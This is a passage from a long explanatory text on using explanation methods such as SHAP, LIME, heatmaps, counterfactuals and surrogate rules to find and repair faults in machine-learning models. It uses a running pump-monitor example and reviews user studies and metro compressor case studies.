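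Counterfactuals are harder to build for signals. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), which builds them for predictive maintenance, methods that treat a time series as a plain list of numbers often produce implausible or discontinuous results. Moving a few points in a vibration signal may flip the model's output even though no real machine could vibrate that way. One remedy is to borrow from real recordings, as *IMFACT* (2026) does. It splits a signal into its component oscillations and swaps some of them, using the closest training example of another class as a guide. Its tests included a fault-detection dataset. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of such methods, still counts plausibility and whether a user can act on the result among the field's particular challenges.

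### Replacing the whole model with rules

The methods described so far each explain a single output. To see what a model does in general, a developer can train a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the opaque one. She runs the pump monitor on a large set of readings, then trains a small decision tree to predict the monitor's outputs rather than the recorded outcomes. She only needs to be able to run the monitor, so a waterworks could use this method on a vendor's product.

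Rules can also come from inside the model. In a forest, every leaf is already a rule, so a program can score all 60,000 rules of the earlier example by how many readings they cover and how often they agree with the whole forest. It then drops comparisons that make little difference and keeps a short list of rules. A support vector machine contains no rules, but its support vectors show roughly where the border between alarm and no alarm is. A program can generate extra readings near that border, label them with the machine's outputs, and fit a tree to them.

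The two-unit network happens to have an exact summary: it raises the alarm whenever the vibration is at least 3 mm/s and the temperature and vibration figures add up to at least 76. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time, so it can't express the sum. A small tree might instead use the rule "at least 3 mm/s and at least 73°C", which gives the right answer for pump 12. But for a pump at 8 mm/s and 70°C, the network raises an alarm and the tree doesn't, so anyone using the tree to investigate that alarm would get an explanation of a different decision.

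*Explainability* warns that a surrogate can match a model closely and still explain it incorrectly. The surrogate may rely on an input that the original ignores if that input is correlated with one the original uses. The chapter also raises the question of why anyone with a highly accurate, readable surrogate would keep the opaque model.

### Going back to the records

A technician who distrusts scores and rules may find it easier to look at past cases. A program can list the past readings closest to pump 12's, along with what happened to each pump. If technicians opened eight of the ten closest pumps and found sound bearings, there is reason to doubt the alarm. But closeness depends on how the program measures distance, and an opaque model may group pumps differently. Similar cases are therefore better evidence about the pump than about the model's reasoning, unless the model also works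 by comparing cases.

A developer can find out which training records changed an output by leaving out one record, training the model again and comparing the results, then repeating this for every other record. If the waterworks has 2,000 maintenance records and each training run takes ten minutes, this would take about two weeks. Researchers have developed faster ways to estimate each record's effect, but Søgaard considers these estimates generally unreliable for deep networks, as the previous section explained.

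Tracing is easier in a forest, where it leads to a wrong label more directly than any other explanation method. The three-tree forest gave pump 12 values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 50%. Suppose the 0.7 came from a leaf with ten training pumps, seven of them recorded as failures, and a technician remembers replacing two of those seven bearings as a precaution. Correcting those two labels lowers the leaf's value to 0.5 and the average to 43%, which clears the alarm. Retraining on the corrected labels might also change the trees, but the developer now knows which records to correct and why.

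### How much explanations vary, and what to do about it

Methods that sample at random, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, can give different results for the same case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation on a forest of 200 trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Patel explained 120 predictions several times each and compared how the inputs ranked. The typical rank correlation between repeats was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. The top three inputs usually stayed the same, so a technician who only wants to know where to look first would rarely notice the variation. An engineer who compares the sizes of scores should repeat the explanation and ignore any difference no larger than the variation between repeats.

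Small changes in data preparation can affect explanations more. Patel replaced exact ages with three, five or ten age groups without changing the forest. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the grouping, 45–94% of people kept the same class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than repetition alone would explain. If a plant starts rounding its temperature readings, its explanations could change while its alarms stay much the same, so engineers should record how they prepared the data along with each explanation.

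Retraining a network changes its heatmaps more than adding slight noise to its inputs does. In the jet-engine study, heatmaps made before and after slight noise was added to the sensor readings had a rank correlation of 0.98. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the correlation between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The comparison covers only two networks and 40 engines, but it matters to anyone who uses heatmaps to check a repair. A developer who retrains the pump monitor to remove the hum and gets a different heatmap can't assume that the correction caused the difference. She should train several models with the correction and several without it, then check whether the heatmaps differ between the two groups.

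Correlated inputs are one reason retrained models differ. Suppose each bearing had two temperature sensors. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on sensor A, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on sensor B. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with such inputs no ranking of inputs by importance can cover every input, match each model and stay the same across retraining. On a set of tumour measurements with 435 pairs of inputs, they counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons between models. For neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. For XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, the figure was 37%, or 23% when every model was tested on the same cases. They argue informally that random forests suffer less, because the trees train separately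 and the credit evens out across them.

They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models, or reporting correlated inputs as a group. Averaging worked well on artificial data, but the order of the least stable tumour pair still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. Averaging is also poorly suited to a repairer, who has only one deployed model to fix. If that model relies on sensor A and sensor A fails, an average that credits both sensors equally hides the model's reliance on A. Grouping is safer because a statement like "the two temperature readings together contributed 0.50" is stable and prompts the technician to check both.

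When readings are correlated, SHAP can also run the model on impossible inputs. It fills in a missing reading from other pumps, so it may combine the temperature of a pump at full load with the vibration of one that is switched off. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output for it may mean little. A developer can restrict SHAP to realistic combinations, but this requires a second model of which readings occur together, and that model may be wrong too.

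Different methods can disagree even if each is perfectly stable. He and colleagues show three explanations of the same output from the code-checking model, in which one method gave a word positive credit, another gave it negative credit, and the third gave it almost none. Methods that disagree may all be correct. At pump 12 the saliency map gave temperature no credit and Integrated Gradients gave it 1, and both were correct, because the first measures the effect of a tiny change and the second measures the effect of a rise from 70°C. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and start from the same reference, and then estimating each method's sampling error. Only the disagreement that remains is worth investigating. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing SHAP and LIME, treats agreement as a sign that the explanation isn't an artefact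 of one technique, but not as proof that the model has learned something true.

Finally, an approximation may fit badly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's weighted sum typically accounted for 55% of the variation in the forest's outputs around a case, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. The fit may be worst where a repairer most needs it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that explanations tended to be less faithful for cases the models got wrong, especially with LIME. How often explanations fail also depends on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on housing data, but on wine data SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%.

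The simplest remedy is to rerun the model with the measured value. If the technician measures 70°C at the bearing, somebody can enter 70°C into the monitor and see whether the alarm clears. This takes seconds and involves no approximation, but a vendor or developer must give the plant a way to do it.

### Turning vibration scores into bearing faults

Attributions are especially hard to use when the model's input is raw vibration data. A quarter of a second of signal can contain 16,000 values, each recording the motion at one instant. A heatmap might show that the 4,210th value mattered and the 4,215th didn't, but an engineer can't use that, because no single instant reveals a bearing fault.

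Engineers look for repetition instead. If the outer ring of a bearing is cracked, each ball that rolls over the crack makes the machine vibrate briefly. The speed and dimensions of the bearing determine how often this happens. For one widely studied test bearing at 1,800 revolutions per minute, a crack in the outer ring produces about 108 strikes per second and a crack in the inner ring about 162. To find the rate, engineers trace the outline of the signal's rising and falling strength, called its envelope, and calculate how much of each frequency the envelope contains. A peak at 108 per second points to a crack in the outer ring.

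Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, express attributions in these frequencies without retraining the model. They split the signal into its envelope and the fast oscillation inside it, and convert the envelope into frequencies. A converter in front of the model then turns the frequencies back into the original signal, so the model gives the same output as before. Because the combined system takes frequencies as input, SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients will assign credit to frequencies.

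They tried this on three neural networks that had learned to detect outer-ring faults from artificially damaged bearings. All three found over 99% of the faults in the training data. On bearings with real wear, the convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal, found 96% of faults. The recurrent network, which processes the signal in sequence, found 81%, and the plain fully connected network found 64%. The networks ranked in the same order by the share of credit that fell on the outer-ring frequency and its multiples, measured on faults that engineers could also have detected. For one real fault, the convolutional network's credit peaked at the outer-ring frequency. The fully connected network missed that fault, and its credit was spread over unrelated peaks.

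This suggests that a developer could spot a weak model before using it on real faults. Accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the weakness. The evidence is limited, since three networks would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. A low share of credit at the expected frequency also doesn't prove that the model is faulty. On faults that engineers could not have seen in the envelope, all three networks relied on something else, which may have been a real signal.

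The translation leaves out part of the signal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CS-SHAP* that two vibrations can repeat at the same rate but differ in pitch, the frequency at which the machine rings after each strike. In their outer-ring recordings, two components both repeated 108 times per second, one at a pitch of 2.87 kHz and the other at 3.4 kHz. Attributions over the envelope credited the rate but couldn't separate the components. Chen and colleagues assign credit to each combination of rate and pitch, and found that the 3.4 kHz component contributed more. They also found that models recognise a healthy bearing partly from the absence of fault components, which a technician might not expect from a list of what "contributed".

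Known fault frequencies help with repair mainly by giving engineers something to compare an explanation with. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that an attribution map has no theoretical reference value of its own, so an expert usually has to judge by eye whether it makes physical sense. If most of the credit for pump 12's alarm fell on the compressor's running frequency and little on any bearing frequency, an engineer could tell the developer which frequency to filter out.

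### Matching methods to the steps of repair

Most of these methods help with locating a cause, and each leaves something for the repairer to find out in another way.

| Method | Question answered | Question left open | Step of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the output respond to changes near this case? | Would a larger change matter? | Locating |
| SHAP | How much did each reading add to this output? | Is the reading correct? | Locating |
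| Heatmap | Which part of the image or signal mattered? | Is that part physically connected to the fault? | Locating |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Would making that change remove the cause? | Locating, choosing a change |
| Surrogate tree or extracted rules | What does the model do in general? | Does the model follow the rules in this case? | Locating, checking for side effects |
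| Similar past cases | What happened to pumps with similar readings? | Did the model treat them as similar? | Noticing |
| Influential training records | Which records moved this output? | Are those records wrong? | Locating, choosing a change |

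## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

Even when an explanation contains a clue to a fault, people may not notice the clue. To test whether they do, researchers put a known fault into a model, show people the model with its explanations, and count how many find the fault. This is a stricter test than asking people whether the explanations helped. Ideally, a second group looks for the same fault without explanations, to show how many people would find it anyway. Several of the studies below had no such group.

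### Quality testers who looked at the answers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells models that recognise animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model had named, and a heatmap of each photograph. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

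Testers gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 under three heatmap methods, and a model trained on wrong labels 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values, and one that had to classify breeds missing from its training data. But they mostly cited the wrong breed names as their reason, not the heatmaps, and anyone who knows dogs could have spotted those errors without an explanation.

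The heatmaps should have mattered most for a fourth faulty model, which relied on a spurious cue. Most testers said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers who had noticed the mismatch still recommended the model.

The heatmaps may not have shown any sign of the wrong labels. In a separate test, the researchers trained one model on correctly labelled photographs of birds and dogs, and another after switching 10% of the labels. For the same mislabelled photographs, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the attribution methods, where 1 means identical. A developer who used heatmaps to look for the wrong labels in the pump records would probably see temperature highlighted whether or not the labels were wrong.

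All the testers saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how well they would have done without them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on a model's answers on a task they know nothing about. A technician at the waterworks is often in that position, since she can't tell whether an alarm is false until she has opened the pump.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

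Suppose an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Without her knowledge, it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish confirming a suspected fault from discovering an unknown one. If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can choose an X-ray that has one and check whether the explanation highlights it. If she has no suspicion, she has to discover the fault, perhaps while looking at X-rays without a tag.

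The researchers built models for both situations. In one, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other models learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that went with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

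Heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who knew what to look for, but they worked less well for the blur. When the researchers compared explanations from faulty and sound models on ordinary images, no method reliably revealed the fault. Heatmaps could also suggest that a sound model relied on a cue when it didn't.

They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the rest. Participants rated whether a dog-breed model was ready for use. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the most influential training images, and some saw the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about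 the cues. Only the concept test helped those who had, and only when the cues were visible. The test also requires someone to think of the concept beforehand.

Discovering a fault is harder partly because a developer may never look at the right case. Suppose 2% of the pump recordings contain the compressor's hum. If a developer examines the explanations of 20 recordings chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the hum is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. She would then have to recognise the compressor's frequency and know that it has nothing to do with bearings.

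Confirming a suspected fault is easier than discovering one, but an explanation may not be the best tool for it. The researchers checked for a faulty model without explanations, by adding the cue and counting how many answers changed. A developer who suspects that the hum is triggering alarms can likewise add it to recordings from quiet pumps and count the new alarms. This measures the effect directly and avoids the false suspicions that a heatmap can raise. Explanations would therefore be most valuable for discovering faults that nobody suspects, but they did worst at that task.

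### Developers who felt they understood

*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) used three online surveys to study whether software developers benefit from explanations. In the first, 212 people rated how much they wanted explanations for familiar kinds of software. People who were comfortable with technology, especially those with a background in computer science, wanted fewer explanations than others did for conventional programs such as web browsers, but about as many for AI systems.

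In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals looked at worked examples of SHAP and LIME. About half considered the tools helpful, and half saw no immediate benefit. Two thirds thought the tools did not improve their ability to judge how far to trust a model. Half of the more experienced participants expected the tools to help at least somewhat with finding faults, and the rest were neutral. The less experienced participants ranged from unsure to sceptical.

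The third survey tested whether people could use these tools to find faults. Its 21 participants examined a model that predicts house values in California, once with the original data and once with data that Weber had altered in two ways. Weber had replaced the income figure in a quarter of the entries with house values above 200,000, and had swapped the names of two inputs, longitude and the number of households. Longitude is one of the most important inputs for this model, and the number of households is one of the least important. After the swap, an explanation would therefore show latitude as very important and "longitude" as almost irrelevant, which should look odd because a location depends on both.

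Two participants using SHAP found one of the faults, and one using LIME found a fault. Yet participants generally gave high ratings to their understanding of the model, the plausibility of the explanations and their confidence in the model. If Weber had collected only these ratings, the tools would have looked successful. There was no significant difference between the two tools.

This result doesn't show that explanations are useless to professionals. Fourteen of the participants were students, and only seven worked as developers, data scientists or researchers. Weber notes that SHAP and LIME give a general understanding of a model and were not built as dedicated debugging tools. The paper describes no group that searched without explanations, so the tools may have helped a little, made no difference or distracted people. The altered incomes were a particularly unsuitable target for SHAP,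 which can't show whether an input is correct. A plot of income against house value might have been more useful.

Weber suspects that experienced developers mainly use such tools to support what they already believe, which would fit the 2022 results on confirming and discovering. The risk is that a developer with the wrong suspicion may also find something in a heatmap that seems to support it.

### Two studies in which people did better

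*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) reports better results from people who were not experts in machine learning. Olson and colleagues trained two programs to play the video game *Space Invaders*, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. For one program, they blanked out the part of the screen that contained the ship, so it could not see its own position. The two programs scored almost the same, and people could not identify the flawed one by watching.

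The 60 participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each program. They then said which program they thought was malfunctioning and which objects it could not detect: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they went through 20 screenshots, ten from each program. They saw each one beside a counterfactual, a similar screen on which the program would have chosen a different move, with the differences highlighted. For each screenshot, they ticked the objects that the program seemed to pay attention to. The software totalled their ticks, showed them the result and asked the original questions again.

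Participants picked the flawed program significantly more often the second time, after seeing explanations. Half had seen counterfactuals generated by a neural network, and half had seen the closest matching frames from real games. In each group, an improvement this large would have a probability of about 0.1% if nothing had really changed. No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from thinking about the question for longer. But explanations probably account for much of it, since participants had learned so little from the videos, and only one called the video useful.

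The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed program's counterfactuals. The program couldn't see the ship, so moving it could not change the program's choices. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which presents a later way of generating counterfactuals, includes examples in which neither the old method nor the new one moved the ship for a flawed program, though both sometimes did for a normal one.

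A single counterfactual would have been weak evidence, because the ship sometimes stays put for a normal program too. But if the ship moved in half of a normal program's counterfactuals, ten in a row would show no movement about once in a thousand times. The running total therefore made the pattern much easier to see. In early trials without this design, participants who could return to the screenshots and videos felt overwhelmed.

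In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic tool with people who work with transformers, the type of network behind language models. The tool measures each component while a network trains and compares the measurements with patterns it learned from 5,556 labelled runs, many with planted faults. It reports whether the run is faulty, which component is responsible, what the root cause is, and which measurements support the diagnosis. In one real case, a code change had disconnected some parameters from the output, but retraining kept adjusting them. Training finished without an error, and the model behaved as before. The tool identified both the faulty component and the cause.

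The study had 21 participants, 15 of whom had debugged transformers before. Each received descriptions and logs of four real faults from open-source projects, along with the tool's diagnosis for two of the faults. They chose a repair for each fault, and the researchers compared it with the one the project's developers had made. Participants were right in 24 of 42 cases (57%) without the diagnosis and in 35 of 42 (83%) with it.

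| Faulty component | Root cause named by the tool | Correct repairs without the tool | Correct repairs with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that controls which words the network can use | Right | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Encoding of word positions | Wrong | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Store of values from earlier words | Wrong | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Choice of attention type for each layer | Wrong | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |

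The tool named the right component every time but the right root cause only once. In the three cases where it named the wrong root cause, the share of correct repairs still rose from 16 of 30 (53%) to 26 of 33 (79%). Knowing the right component was apparently enough for many developers to work out the root cause from the logs. But in the last row, accuracy rose by only 11 percentage points while average confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.1 out of 5, so a partly wrong diagnosis can make people more confident without making them much more accurate.

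The participants only had to choose a repair on a form. Jahan and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate because the study was small. All four cases contained a real fault, so the study doesn't show what developers would do after a false alarm. False alarms could be common. In tests on one family of transformers, with equal numbers of faulty and sound runs, the tool caught 85% of the faulty runs, and 80% of the runs it flagged were faulty. This implies that it also flagged about 21% of the sound runs. At those rates, if only one run in twenty were faulty, more than four in five flags would be false.

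### Why these explanations worked

Participants in both studies knew that something was wrong. Olson's group told its participants that one program had a faulty sensor and gave them four objects to choose from. Jahan's group described the symptoms and asked for a repair. Neither task required people to suspect a fault in a model that seemed to be working, so both are closer to confirming a fault than to discovering one.

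A shortlist isn't enough by itself, because people in the 2022 study who knew about the possible cues still got no help from heatmaps. In the successful studies, the explanations also pointed to something on the shortlist. A ship that never moves suggests that the model can't detect the ship, and naming a component rules out repairs elsewhere. With a heatmap, viewers still have to decide whether the highlighted evidence is legitimate and what to do about it.

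The successful explanations also provided information that was hard to get otherwise. Before settling on the hidden ship, Olson and colleagues tried other flaws, but people could detect them just by watching the program play. A program that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers. A developer may find faults like these with less effort by watching the model's behaviour.

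For the pump monitor, this suggests giving the technician a short list of possible causes and the evidence that would distinguish them. The transformer tool does something similar, but only because it was trained on thousands of labelled faults, most of them coding mistakes that its makers could plant in large numbers. A waterworks is unlikely to have a comparable collection of bad sensors, wrong labels and misleading hums.

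### What practitioners do when a model fails

For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they deal with failures in computer vision. All had worked for at least three years in industry or public organisations. They received an imaginary assignment from a company that wanted to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. In the scenario, an intern had trained a model to recognise kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms from photographs found on the web. The practitioners saw the model's accuracy, a table of its mistakes and sample images, and described how they would decide whether it was ready to use.

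The researchers had hidden several problems in the assignment. For example, the web photographs were bright and professional, while the users would take ordinary pictures at home. Most practitioners started with the visible errors, such as dining rooms that the model mistook for kitchens. Only six worried that their tests might miss mistakes the model made with high confidence. Three quarters of the practitioners with moderate or high experience in computer vision discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer brought it up.

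When the practitioners suspected a cause, they often went straight to a correction, such as adding data or changing the network, and checked whether accuracy improved. Only three described a way to test the idea first. One would look for what the misclassified images had in common, such as white kitchens, then cover parts of an image to see how the output changed. Testing an idea this way is usually quicker than retraining a model, and a better result after retraining doesn't prove that the idea was right.

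The practitioners used almost no explanations except heatmaps. Some used them to find misleading features, some to check whether the network had learned anything sensible, and many to show clients how a finished model worked. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore," but a model can reach that accuracy by relying on a spurious cue.

Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners what they would do with an imaginary model, and the practitioners might have been more thorough with a real one. But the interviews suggest that the laboratory studies may overestimate how often explanations reveal faults, because their participants were told to look for them.

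Developers can also search for faults without explanations. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses an AI model to label images by features such as lighting, background and whether something blocks the view. It then searches combinations of labels for groups of at least ten images on which the model being tested does badly. It found about 500 such groups for CLIP, a widely used image model. The waterworks could similarly compare false alarms by pump design, age and location, and might find that they cluster beside compressors. It could do this without suspecting the hum, but it would have to record where the compressors are and which alarms were false, and its records would have to include healthy pumps near compressors.

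### How much is an explanation worth?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To specify the decision, they list the possible states of the world and how likely each one is, the available actions, and the utility of each action in each state. The value of an explanation z to someone who uses it perfectly is then

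value = E[max_a E[u(a, s) | z]] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

where s is the true state, a is an action, u is its utility and E is an average over what might happen. The first term is the expected result of choosing the best action after seeing the explanation, and the second is the expected result of choosing without it.

Suppose a bad sensor causes 40% of false alarms like pump 12's, and wrong labels, the hum and a new pump design cause 20% each. Each cause needs a different repair, and the right repair scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. The explanation attributes the alarm to vibration if the hum is the cause, and to temperature in the other three cases. Checking the sensor against a thermometer shows whether the sensor is wrong.

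| Information available | Chance of choosing the right repair |
|---|---|
| Only how common each cause is | 40% |
| Explanation | 60% |
| Thermometer reading | 60% |
| Explanation and thermometer reading | 80% |
| Explanation, thermometer reading and pump design | 100% |

With no other information, repairing the sensor is the best choice, and it is right 40% of the time. The explanation raises this by 20 percentage points because it identifies the hum, so in this example it helps exactly as much as a thermometer.

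The value of an explanation also depends on what the repairer already does. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish how much an explanation could improve people's judgement from how much it actually does. For example, a technician who always checks the temperature first might be right 60% of the time, and the explanation could raise that to 80%. If a trial found that it raised her accuracy only to 65%, she would be getting a quarter of the possible benefit, and training or a clearer display might help her get more. If she could already hear the hum in the recording, the explanation would add nothing, however well she understood it.

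The researchers also prove that a perfect reasoner gains nothing from an explanation that depends only on the model's input and output, because the reasoner already has all the information it contains. Such explanations can help people only because people can't extract everything from the raw data. The proof doesn't apply directly to debugging, where a developer may not have seen the model's parameters and can learn something about them from an explanation.

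For debugging, Guo and colleagues treat the corrected model as the action and its accuracy on new cases as the utility. This measure is demanding because a developer who finds the fault but introduces new errors scores lower. None of the studies above measured the accuracy of a corrected model. The testers rated models, Weber's participants looked for faults, and Jahan's chose repairs without carrying them out. Accuracy may be the wrong utility for a waterworks, since a missed failure can destroy a pump while a false alarm leads to an inspection. When the right utility is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a range of utilities and reporting the worst case.

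Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment also shows that comparing people who see explanations only with people who see none can be misleading. Participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. LIME heatmaps improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted words at random improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Perhaps the highlighting made people read more carefully. A trial at the waterworks should therefore include a group that sees random scores, so the developer can tell whether technicians benefit from the explanation's information about the model or just from taking a second look.

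## How do explanations fare with plant operators and maintenance technicians?

People who work on equipment usually want to know what is wrong with the machine, and an unexplained alarm can lead them to repair the wrong thing. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) retell a story they describe as well known in predictive maintenance. A train went into the workshop because of an alarm in its compressed-air unit. The workshop replaced the wrong part, and the train returned with the same problem a few hours after going back into service. The paper gives no date or source for the story, so it is only an anecdote, but it shows why a more accurate alarm wouldn't always help, since the alarm was right and the workshop didn't know what to repair. Pashami and colleagues argue that a maintenance system's effectiveness depends much more on how operators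 respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are.

Most evidence from plants is about repairing equipment, and it consists largely of demonstrations and workers' opinions about prototypes. There is much less evidence that explanations help these workers repair a model.

### Compressors on the Porto metro

Gama's group built an explanation system for the compressors on Metro do Porto trains in Portugal. The compressed air feeds, among other things, the suspension that keeps a carriage level however many passengers board. The compressors have no backup, so a failure takes the train out of service. Sensors and control signals supply sixteen readings every second.

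The alarm comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reproduce them. The researchers trained it on normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. Its error is the average squared difference between the readings and the reproduction. If two rescaled sensor readings are 9 and 4 and the network returns 7 and 4, the error is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2. The alarm goes off when several errors in a row exceed a threshold. The network needs no labelled failures, which suits a dataset with only three, but a mechanic can't tell from a single error figure which part to inspect.

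A surrogate model learns if-then rules that predict the error from the readings. Failures are so rare that a rule learner can score well by always predicting a small error, so the researchers repeat the unusual examples in the training data. For example, one with an error 3.2 standard deviations from the average appears four times. Repetition increased the number of rules from four to six, and the number that predicted an error above the alarm threshold from zero to two.

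When the alarm sounds, workshop staff see the rule that triggered it. On 22 March 2022 the rule was "B1_H1 > 1.5", meaning that the pressure signal H1 was high while the compressor was starting to fill the air tanks. The researchers traced this to a faulty control valve that let air escape during filling. A SHAP chart of the same failure showed contributions from many sensors, while the rule included only one, which is an advantage for someone deciding what to take apart.

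The rule for an alarm on 28 February was less helpful. It listed compressor pressure and oil temperature, although the researchers attributed the alarm to an air leak. The oil temperature was a side effect of the compressor working constantly. A mechanic who took the rule literally might have started with the oil. Pashami and colleagues note that this is a general difficulty in complex machines, where a sensor's reading also depends on the components around the one it monitors.

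Gama and colleagues report that the rules correctly identified the cause of all three failures. However, the rules don't fully account for the alarms. The autoencoder's errors were 3.83, 2.82 and 2.74, all above the alarm threshold of 2.57, but the rules predicted errors of only 1.63, 1.52 and 1.61, too low to trigger an alarm.

It is also unclear what the correct causes were. García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams*, used recordings from the same metro and months. Their list of failures gives different causes for two of the three:

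| Alarm | Sensors in the rule | Cause according to Gama and colleagues | Nearest failure listed by García-Méndez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | Compressor pressure, oil temperature | Air leak in the systems that the compressor supplies | Air leak in the air dryer, 28 February |
| 22 March 2022 | H1 | Faulty control valve in the compressor unit | Air leak in the systems that the compressor supplies, 23 March |
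| 30 May 2022 | Oil temperature, compressor pressure | Oil leak | Oil leak in the compressor, 30 May |

Some of the difference may be in the wording, since a valve that lets air escape is also a leak. But a workshop has to know whether to open the air dryer or search the suspension, and nobody can judge whether an explanation is right without a reliable record of what the repair crew found.

Metro engineers and maintenance staff compared the alarms with the repair reports and found that the system had detected every failure that took a train out of service. The staff also said it helped them understand behaviour the manufacturer had not described. But nobody compared repairs made with and without the rules, so we don't know whether the rules help mechanics replace fewer wrong parts.

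The system also flagged many abnormal episodes that didn't take a train out of service. Some may have been early wear, which would require work on the compressor, and others may have been false alarms, which would require work on the model. A rule that names H1 doesn't show which of the two occurred. The autoencoder also continues to train on readings it has classed as normal, so it might learn to treat a leak as normal if the leak grew slowly enough. It would then raise no alarm, and there would be no explanation to reveal the fault in the model.

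### One alarm explained to two audiences

García-Méndez and colleagues object that rules such as "B1_TP3 > 7345 and B5_MC > 1925" are hard to understand. Their own system uses a random forest of 50 trees that keeps learning as readings arrive, and it produces separate explanations for machine-learning experts and maintenance experts.

The machine-learning experts see which of the forest's inputs mattered most. In the sample explanation, the first is "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window", which measures how fast the pressure in the air tanks fluctuated over a certain period. The maintenance experts get a dashboard that shows the values and status of the most relevant sensors, with plots of normal and abnormal behaviour, and a plain-language explanation. The sample text reports that the pressure had been abnormal for more than 30 minutes at the air dryer and more than 10 minutes in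 the tanks, and that the airflow had been abnormal for more than two minutes. It then predicts an air leak in the air dryer. A mechanic can compare these statements with the gauges.

The list of important inputs can leave out relevant evidence, though. A program follows a set of readings down each tree and counts an input only when its value is above the threshold at a comparison. It then lists the five inputs it counted most often. If an input mattered because its value was low, the program doesn't count it. This could be a serious omission for a compressor, since a leak can lower the pressure.

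The forest classified 99.62% of readings correctly, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle the next failure. The data contain only one failure of each kind, so neither the forest nor its explanations have been tested on a second oil leak. In the test, the forest classified each reading and then received the correct label to learn from. The oil leak lasted almost three days, so after the first labelled readings the forest mostly had to recognise more of the same leak. In service, nobody would supply those labels while the leak was happening.

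García-Méndez and colleagues say the explanations can reduce diagnosis time, but didn't test them with maintenance staff. They plan to collect productivity figures from the metro operator in future experiments.

### What plant workers told the EXPLAIN project

The EXPLAIN Project asked workers about explanations more directly. From May 2022 to April 2025, its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden developed explanation systems for eight industrial uses. ITEA, the research programme that included the project, reports that the partners first observed and interviewed experts at their workplaces, then built prototypes and asked users for their opinions. The project's guidebook summarises the reactions in words instead of test scores.

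One prototype came from the engineering company ABB and the German power company LEAG. It shows power-plant operators several kinds of explanation when a model detects an anomaly:

| Explanation | Question it answers | Operators' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Where does the anomaly come from? | Most helpful, because it would guide a field operator to the location |
| Counterfactual | How should the signal have looked? | Mostly very helpful, because current systems don't compare actual with normal values |
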